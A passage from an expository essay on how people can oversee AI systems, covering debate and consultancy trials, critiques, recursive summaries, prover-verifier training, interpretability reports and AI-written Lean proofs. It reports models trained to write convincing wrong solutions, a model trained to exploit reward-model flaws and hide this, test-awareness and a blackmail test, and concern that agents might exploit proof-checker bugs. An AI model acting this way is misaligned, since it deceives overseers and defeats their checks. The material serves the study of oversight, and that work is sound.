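The list made no significant difference overall (p = .19). Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = .027). The other 39 earned $15 for each correct answer, and the list made no difference to them. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help someone find the answer. For example, one suggestion for a Lojban question was to check the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was identical in both options.

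People in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms one claim in an answer may become more confident in the answer's conclusion, even if the claim has little to do with it.

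That is plausible, but the design can't rule out another explanation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the easiest sources to find may be misleading, so people might have moved towards the wrong answer without seeing GPT-4's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people's research on the same questions with and without the model's answer. Only ten people worked without it, and Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately. Their results also varied widely, with two of them beating all 106 people in the main experiment and another two scoring 50% and 58%.

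Both models date from 2023. People would find it even harder to improve on the answers of a newer model that is right more often. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right. A judge who corrects half of its 20 errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers fixes ten answers and spoils about 20. This lowers overall accuracy, but the judge might still be worth having if the ten errors were dangerous and the 20 wrong rejections only caused delay. Trials that report only overall accuracy don't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

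These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. People could have gained much of their advantage by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

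### A trial without hidden texts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no private source. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known science and technology, in three turns each of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in under three minutes. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. The researchers selected judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

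Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps judges but consultancy doesn't. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups of that size, a final difference of nine points could also be due to chance. The debate group started well below 50%, and a group that starts that low will tend to improve even if some of its members just guess again.

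But two other groups in the study read debates before discussing them, and both started at about 50%. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after the debate. So the debates probably helped, though judges still got about four in ten questions wrong. The consultant again had to argue for the wrong statement half the time, so the trial doesn't show whether debate would beat open consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes that fairer comparison, but with models as judges.

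Judges' confidence gave some indication of when to trust them. Among people who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, but only about 28% of judgments were that confident. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before it. Discussion between judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards.

Results from model judges don't carry over to people. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

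### Critiques and summaries

A 600-word debate takes little time to read, but much of what overseers have to judge is far longer. A model can reduce the reading by writing a *critique* that points to a possible mistake, so that the overseer only has to look at that passage. William Saunders and others proposed critiques as an aid for human evaluators in 2022, and Nat McAleese and others used them to find bugs in model-written code in 2024. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) that critiques and debate both rely on the hypothesis that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

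Suppose 10 of 100 changes to a program are faulty, and a critic flags eight of them along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. The reviewer has 26 passages to examine instead of 100 changes to read. She will miss the two faults the critic didn't flag, and she has to recognise that 18 of the complaints are mistaken. If she can't, a critique of the critique may help, as Khan and colleagues suggest, and the exchange becomes a debate.

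The trials above give some reason for caution. In the two-turn trial, paid professionals wrote critiques as rebuttals, and these didn't make judges more accurate. Models can also be worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. Recchia and colleagues cite a finding that models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program even when they can write a correct one.

The other way to shorten the reading is a *recursive summary*, which Jeff Wu and others used for whole books in 2021. A model summarises each part of a text, then summarises those summaries, and repeats this until the summary is short enough. A chain of thought of 750,000 words takes about 52 hours to read (see "How fast people read, remember and review"). If each summary condenses 7,500 words into 750, the model writes 100 summaries, condenses those into ten, and condenses the ten into one, which the overseer can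 read in about three minutes.

She can check the last summary by reading the ten that it condenses, which takes about half an hour. Following one branch down to the original text takes three such checks, or about an hour and a half, and covers only one of the 100 parts. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail has only a 73% chance of remaining after all three rounds. A mistake may be especially likely to disappear, because the model that writes the summary may not detect it and so may leave it out.

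In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of the model DeepSeek R1's chains of thought, and explanations written afterwards, as easier to follow than the originals. These ratings may not show how much people understood, since model judges' ratings were a poor guide to what people learned in the circuit trial (see "Experiments that taught people what a machine had learned"). A summary could also make an error harder to notice if it leaves out the step that would have revealed it.

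### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to write text that is easier to check, instead of shortening its text afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to primary-school maths problems. The model solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

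They then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. People could reliably tell whether a solution was correct if the model wrote it before this training. They were slower and less accurate with the solutions it wrote afterwards, especially for problems it couldn't reliably solve.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a training game with two models, a large *prover* that writes solutions and a small *verifier* that judges them:

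1. Train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat.

Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, until they did as well as they had with the original model. This result is useful because nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. The verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, had stood in for a person with little time.

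The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of enough paint to cover 1,150 square feet, when a gallon costs $50 and covers 400. The sneaky solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gets $100 each instead of $75. Everything after the division follows correctly, so a reader with 45 seconds could easily miss the mistake. In a pilot with ten people, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month, so tiredness could also explain the fall.

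The game needs a suitable verifier and a supply of problems with known answers. When the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, or as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to read. The prover's accuracy could fall below 20% when the researchers rewarded it only for convincing the verifier, not for being correct. More generally, training a model on the verdicts of hurried evaluators can raise the evaluators' error rate, because it rewards errors they miss as well as correct answers they approve.

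The model trained to write solutions that people could check was less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model solves the problem in whatever way works best, and a second, the translator, turns the result into a solution that a verifier can check. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained roughly as before was right 22.3% of the time, though Kim and Lee note that it couldn't work through the problem before writing its solution, which may account for much of the gap. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better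 organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.

They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, which is a much weaker requirement than matching how the solver got there. The overseer may therefore be reading a sound argument that the solver never used. That is fine if she only wants to check the answer to a maths problem, but if she wants to know why a model recommended something, a separate argument for the same recommendation could mislead her. Kirchner and colleagues similarly define legibility by whether a reader can verify a solution, regardless of how the model reasoned.

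### What a correct verdict leaves open

A judge can be right without understanding the argument. She might recognise a decisive quote, trust a model that happens to be right, or guess, which works half the time when there are two options. Some of the people who questioned GPT-3.5 about contract law reached the right answer because the model contradicted itself. Looking for contradictions is a good way to check an answer, but it doesn't require learning any law, and it wouldn't help with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

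*ReTrace* (2025) measures how well people understand a model's reasoning separately from how well they judge its answer. Participants study a model's chain of thought, describe the main strategy, find the step where the model became confident, and point out any unnecessary steps. They also judge whether the final answer is correct. Because all the questions are about the text they have just studied, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a participant could use the same reasoning on a new case.

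Carro and colleagues came closer to testing that. One group in their experiment read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance. A second group, who answered the question they had read about, were right 57.6% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest, based on this similarity, that the benefit carries over. But with groups of this size, the first group's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 13 points lower to 15 points higher than the second group's.

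Even a clear improvement would have a simpler explanation than judges absorbing the reasoning. Anyone who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners existed can guess that the accident involved one. A better test would use new cases in which the debate's conclusion no longer holds but its reasoning still gives the right answer. Judges who remembered only who won would get those cases wrong.

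## What people can take from reports on a model's internal workings

The judges in those experiments read arguments that might not match anything the model had computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of such a mismatch. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, one set of calculations had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

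The researchers found this using a method called circuit tracing and described it in an *interpretability report*, an account for human readers of how a model's internal workings produced its behaviour. An overseer can use such a report without relying on the model's description of itself, but she still has to rely on the method and the people who used it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had simply memorised the answer. Their method has five steps:

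1. Train a replacement. A model's neurons, its smallest computing units, often respond to several unrelated things. A second network imitates them using 30 million *features*, of which only a few hundred are active on any one token. Many features correspond to something people recognise, such as Texas.
2. Draw an *attribution graph*. Each active feature is a node, and each link shows how strongly one node raises or lowers another. The graph explains why the model produced one particular token.
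3. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and links that have little influence on that token.
4. Read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group those that play the same role.
5. Draw a simple diagram of the groups and write the story that it suggests.

In the final diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then activate "say Austin". The diagram also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to the answer, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and memory.

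Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation on the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave words that weren't capitals. These results are strong evidence for the explanation because either test could have contradicted it.

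A reader can understand this story in about a minute and use it to predict what happens with Oakland, but it is harder to know how widely it applies. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain cases but don't guarantee that it operates in others.

### What each step leaves out

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured some of what this method loses, partly on a smaller research model with 18 layers.

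| Step | What it leaves out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Anything the features fail to reproduce | The same most likely next token as the small model on 50% of test prompts |
| Graph | How the model decides which earlier words to use | Not measured |
| Pruning | Nodes and links with little influence | 70% completeness with 55 nodes, for one prompt |
| Diagram | Parts that the researchers find uninteresting | Deliberately not measured |

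The 50% comes from fairly hard prompts, which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, the researchers add *error nodes*, corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. Nobody can interpret these nodes. *Completeness* is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes people can interpret. Pruned nodes count as error nodes.

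Multiplying the two percentages would not show how much of the behaviour the diagram explains, because one is a share of prompts and the other is a share of influence within a graph.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For the same prompt, which asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had 87% completeness and one with 27 nodes had 58%. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. (For the theoretical limit on short and completely faithful explanations, see "How short a complete explanation of a model can be".)

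Sometimes the graph of a model's reasoning leaves out the part that matters. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked its answer "B" to the option marked (B) but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In another case, a user asked in scrambled spelling for a program to steal passwords, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. This is a bad sign for oversight, since attackers have good reason to use unusual prompts.

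The labels can also be wrong. Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can see how a feature responds to every pair of numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when they labelled these features from examples of text alone. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. They expect it to be much harder to distinguish between dozens of features involved in refusing a request.

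### Hours of work for one token

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that each prompt takes a few hours of work, even when it is only tens of words long. If "a few" means three and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying account takes about 12 hours and explains one token.

An overseer who reads only the finished diagram avoids this work, but she would have to repeat much of it to check whether the researchers labelled the features correctly.

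Models can now do some of the labelling. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini do it for about 5 cents on a small graph and 60 cents on one with around 585 features. It described each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into groups. For 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show how the model being studied worked.

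Patel and colleagues also compared automated groups of features with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and picked the one feature out of ten that it judged to belong. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for automated groups of similar size, and 22% for random groups. The score rose to 93% when GPT-5 mini sorted every feature in the graph. That figure may be inflated, because the nine wrong options came from features left out of the groups, and sorting every feature leaves fewer plausible wrong options. A language model also wrote the descriptions of the human groups, so the test compares the groups, not people's own labels.

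*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested labels more directly. Given a label, a model predicted which words in a text would activate the group, or which answers the group would promote. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual results, so a perfect label would score 1.

| Average over eight groups | Human labels | Model-written labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which words activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
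| Which answers it promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison is biased towards the automated labels, because Arora and colleagues generated several candidates and kept whichever scored best on the texts used in the comparison. Some labels were also poor, which the averages don't show. For the words that activate "say Austin", the model-written label scored 0.44 and the human-written one 0.67.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a test closer to the California swap. The test changes the features in a group and compares the effect with that of changing a matched random set. This is better evidence that a group does what its label describes, but none of these tests measures what a person learns from the labels.

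Even when labelling is cheap, it also leaves people with a lot to read. At these rates, labelling a separate graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would cost between $50 and $600, and someone would then have to read 1,000 diagrams.

### Turning internal states into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's internal state in English rather than in a graph. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. The method uses two modified copies of the model. The *verbalizer* describes an activation in words, and the *reconstructor* estimates the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the estimate is close to the original.

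If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where 𝔼 means the average over many activations. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions lose at least a fifth of the variation.

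A description can score well without making sense to a person. The two copies could develop a private code, like the teacher and learner who agree to use input 17 for rule 17. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and then penalised it for straying too far from that style. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as the score improved. With these precautions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so there was little sign of a code.

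The descriptions have already helped researchers find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that it was the user's first language. The researchers suspected a problem in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They didn't need every detail in the descriptions to be right, because they could check their suspicion against the data.

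Many details in these reports are wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one report named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of such false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the reports for themes.

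The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, for each activation. Describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 3.75 million words, which would take about 260 hours to read at average speed. An overseer therefore has to read the descriptions for only a few tokens or have another model read them.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

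A more basic objection is that a description can score well without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that makes two claims. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to rebuild the activation. The second, which is the one an overseer would care about, could then be false without lowering the score.

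Unlike a reconstruction score, the Texas experiment tested a prediction about what the model would do. If the "Texas" features had played no part in the answer, swapping them for "California" features should not have produced "Sacramento".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is hardest in the cases with the highest stakes. Suppose a description suggests that a model believes someone is testing it. Researchers can make the prompt more realistic and see whether such descriptions become rarer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they generally did. But the internal state being described might only track how artificial the prompt looks, and nobody can check this by observing the model's belief directly.

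I think Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but some of the descriptions have better evidence behind them. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description of the model's internal state, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to that state. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the choice, but not that the state is a belief. An overseer may not need to know whether it is a belief if the description lets her predict how the model's choice will change.

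The proposed remedy is to edit only the explanatory part of a description and run the reconstructor again. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, researchers mark that part as unverified in the report. If it changes, they can use the difference to alter the model's state and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They would also list the part that identifies the state separately from the part that explains it, so that readers don't take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

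### Teaching instead of reporting

All of these reports are the same for every reader. In 2025, Been Kim and others proposed *agentic interpretability*, in which the model talks with a user, infers what she knows, and adapts its explanations to her. This could help when a teacher doesn't know what the learner believes (see "The fewest examples that can teach a rule"). However, the method relies on a cooperative model, and they consider it less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method.

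John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim suggested in the same year that people and models may need new words for ideas that existing words don't fit. To demonstrate this, they taught a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. These words gave people control over the model, but stood for ideas people already understood. An overseer instead needs a word for one of the model's ideas that she can learn to use correctly. She would still have to learn its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas, but afterwards a single word could replace a long explanation.

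### When another model does the reading

If descriptions of a model's internals are too long for a person to read, another model can summarize them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training, and to hide this. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. It could do so with the verbalizer's descriptions, even without the training data, but features of the kind used in older tools did not reliably help.

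The result depended on which layer the researchers trained the verbalizer on. When they used a later layer, the verbalizer's descriptions often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, the common cause of those biases. A person reading only the auditor's final report might not realise that another layer would have given different results.

An auditor can also look at the wrong tokens. The researchers measured how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested by sampling 50 tokens from each conversation and having another model grade the description for each one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. Yet in a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail someone, this method found less suspicion than Opus 4.6 had expressed in its text, because the sampled tokens mostly missed the short passage where it did so.

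Patel and colleagues used a similar filter to search for interesting behaviour. GPT-5 mini labelled 1,000 graphs, GPT-5.4 rated them, and people reviewed the top ten and found two worth presenting. Labelling them all by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. An overseer using such a filter can review a random sample of the remaining graphs to estimate how much it misses, though the sample could easily miss a single dangerous case.

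A reader can check a summary most easily if it names a specific mechanism, because someone can alter that mechanism and see whether the model's output changes as predicted. If the auditor reports finding nothing wrong, there is no mechanism to test. Developers can instead plant faults in other models, as in the reward-model experiment, and count how often the auditor finds them. The auditor may still find planted faults more often than real ones, because developers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

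## AI-written proofs that can be checked faster than they can be understood

In mathematics, a computer can check all of a model's work even if nobody understands it. The model has to write its argument as a *formal proof*, which spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. In the autumn of 2026, AI models began to produce proofs much faster than people could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed six weeks later.

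### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians mostly write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Its original purpose was to prove that code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. For example, the statement might be "the square of an even number is even". An even number is 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so its square is 4*k*², which is 2 × 2*k*² and therefore even. In Lean, the proof has to supply the definition of "even" and the rule of algebra behind each of these steps. A small program, the *kernel*, then checks every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. In cross-examination, by contrast, a debate judge relies on a critic to find the one bad step.

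Proofs in Lean can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in the Mathlib library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how much faster writing formal proofs has become. People took about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, in about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

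The kernel could have a bug that lets a false proof through. Lean users therefore export important proofs and run them through checkers that other people have written, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that this began to seem inadequate because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

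The proof about con-leche also has to be checked, and so does whatever checks it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count this kind of regress among three fatal flaws of automated proof. It is a real limit, because at some point people have to trust a piece of software, a computer and a few axioms. But human referees face the same regress, and they also get tired.

### What a person still has to read

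A valid proof may still prove the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily this can happen with a short attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n:\quad n \ge 3 \ \Longrightarrow\ a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a typing error requires *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

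To know what a statement means, a person also has to read the definitions it uses. Mathlib's definitions are fairly safe because experts have vetted them, but many subjects aren't in Mathlib yet. Buzzard describes an attempt at the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state it. The company Axiom has an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. What the theorem means depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof exists, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

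About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant a computer had checked the main result would be wrong about one time in eight. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted for a sign error.

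Reading statements takes much less work than reading proofs, but people still have to do it. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard noted in his Xena post that nobody had systematically done these checks for many of the papers, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function ζ, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The values of *s* where it returns zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all the others lie on a single vertical line:

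$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quotes his four-page note, in which he writes that he found it "working with Claude". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as adding that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

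A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. The organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed the statement, which rests on four checks:

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
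3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it.

Only the first check requires a person to understand any mathematics. People had done that check before the proof existed, which is largely why one day was enough. Buzzard's example of the simple groups shows how much longer checking could take if the definitions were new.

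Other people have repeated the checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a second, independently written kernel on the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved results) that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The run also covered Alpöge's proof of a more general version of the hypothesis.

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he was joking and that the true figure was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At 300 words a page, reading 60,000 pages once at average speed would take about 1,260 hours, or almost 160 eight-hour days, and nobody follows new mathematics that quickly.

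McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, from the Chinese news site 科学网 (2026), reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was inclined to believe the proof but thought its ideas would take time to understand. It also reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still lists it as unsolved. Clay's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance.

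### Shortening the proof

Alpöge had said of his 17 million lines, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein and others checked it within days.

Sernau's group also posted a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof isn't necessarily the easiest to follow. If the written version shrank in the same proportion as the code did for the readable edition, its 60,000 pages would become about 1,060, or 22 hours of reading. This is only a rough estimate, because code and prose may not shrink together, but it suggests that the original length was a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

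Rubinstein has been writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI tools. The 164-page first draft appeared a day after Alpöge's announcement, and the 265-page second draft appeared the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It uses published theorems to prove the estimates for suitable cases, and it reduces the main inequality to 13 further hypotheses, which it leaves unproved.

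Someone reading at average speed could finish the guide's 265 pages in about six hours and learn the outline of the argument. She would have to take the 13 hypotheses on trust, and the Lean proof supports them only indirectly. The kernel checked Alpöge's code but not the guide's translation of it into classical terms. The guide is a working draft, and a mistranslation could mislead her about why the theorem holds.

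A good way to test whether a mathematician understands a proof is to ask where else its argument works. Alpöge suggests in a note that the method may extend to an even more general hypothesis. A mathematician who understood the proof could say which steps would carry over and which might fail, which nobody could work out just from knowing that Lean had accepted it.

### Two results that experts took in sooner

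The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You get a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three yes-or-no variables has the right value, and you have to find values that satisfy the whole list. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try. The hypothesis was that the running time of any method must grow exponentially, taking at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

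In the same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and others, November 2026), but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

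That objection may help explain the speed. Readers have much less to learn from a proof that builds on work they already know, as with the translation of Bun. The refutation had a different advantage, because one method that solves 3-SAT faster is enough to refute the hypothesis. A reader can try a method on small cases and look for the step that saves time. The Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros, so no single example shows why it is true.

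These explanations are plausible, but three cases aren't enough to establish them. The cases also differ in what the experts achieved. People who write a simpler proof themselves have probably absorbed the main idea. A committee could accept a proof without fully understanding it, and five specialists are only part of the field. The Riemann proof became far shorter within days, but Claude did some of that work, so the shorter version doesn't show that any person had understood the longer one.

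### Twenty times longer

The Riemann proof is an extreme case, but AI-written proofs tend to be long. Researchers measured this in a December 2026 preprint on what they call *compression debt*. The figures here come from Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary, so they deserve some caution.

Compression debt measures how much of a proof the author writes out in full instead of splitting into *lemmas*, which are smaller, named results. Suppose a proof needs the same 50-line argument ten times. Writing it out each time takes 500 lines, but proving it once as a lemma and adding ten one-line references takes only 60. A reader then has to learn the argument only once, and other proofs can use the lemma too.

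The researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about 20 times longer and had far more compression debt. Both people and agents were less likely to build on a theorem with high debt. Among theorems of the same length, the agents built on ones with about the same debt as people did, which suggests that they have much the same preferences as people when choosing what to use, even though their own proofs have far more debt.

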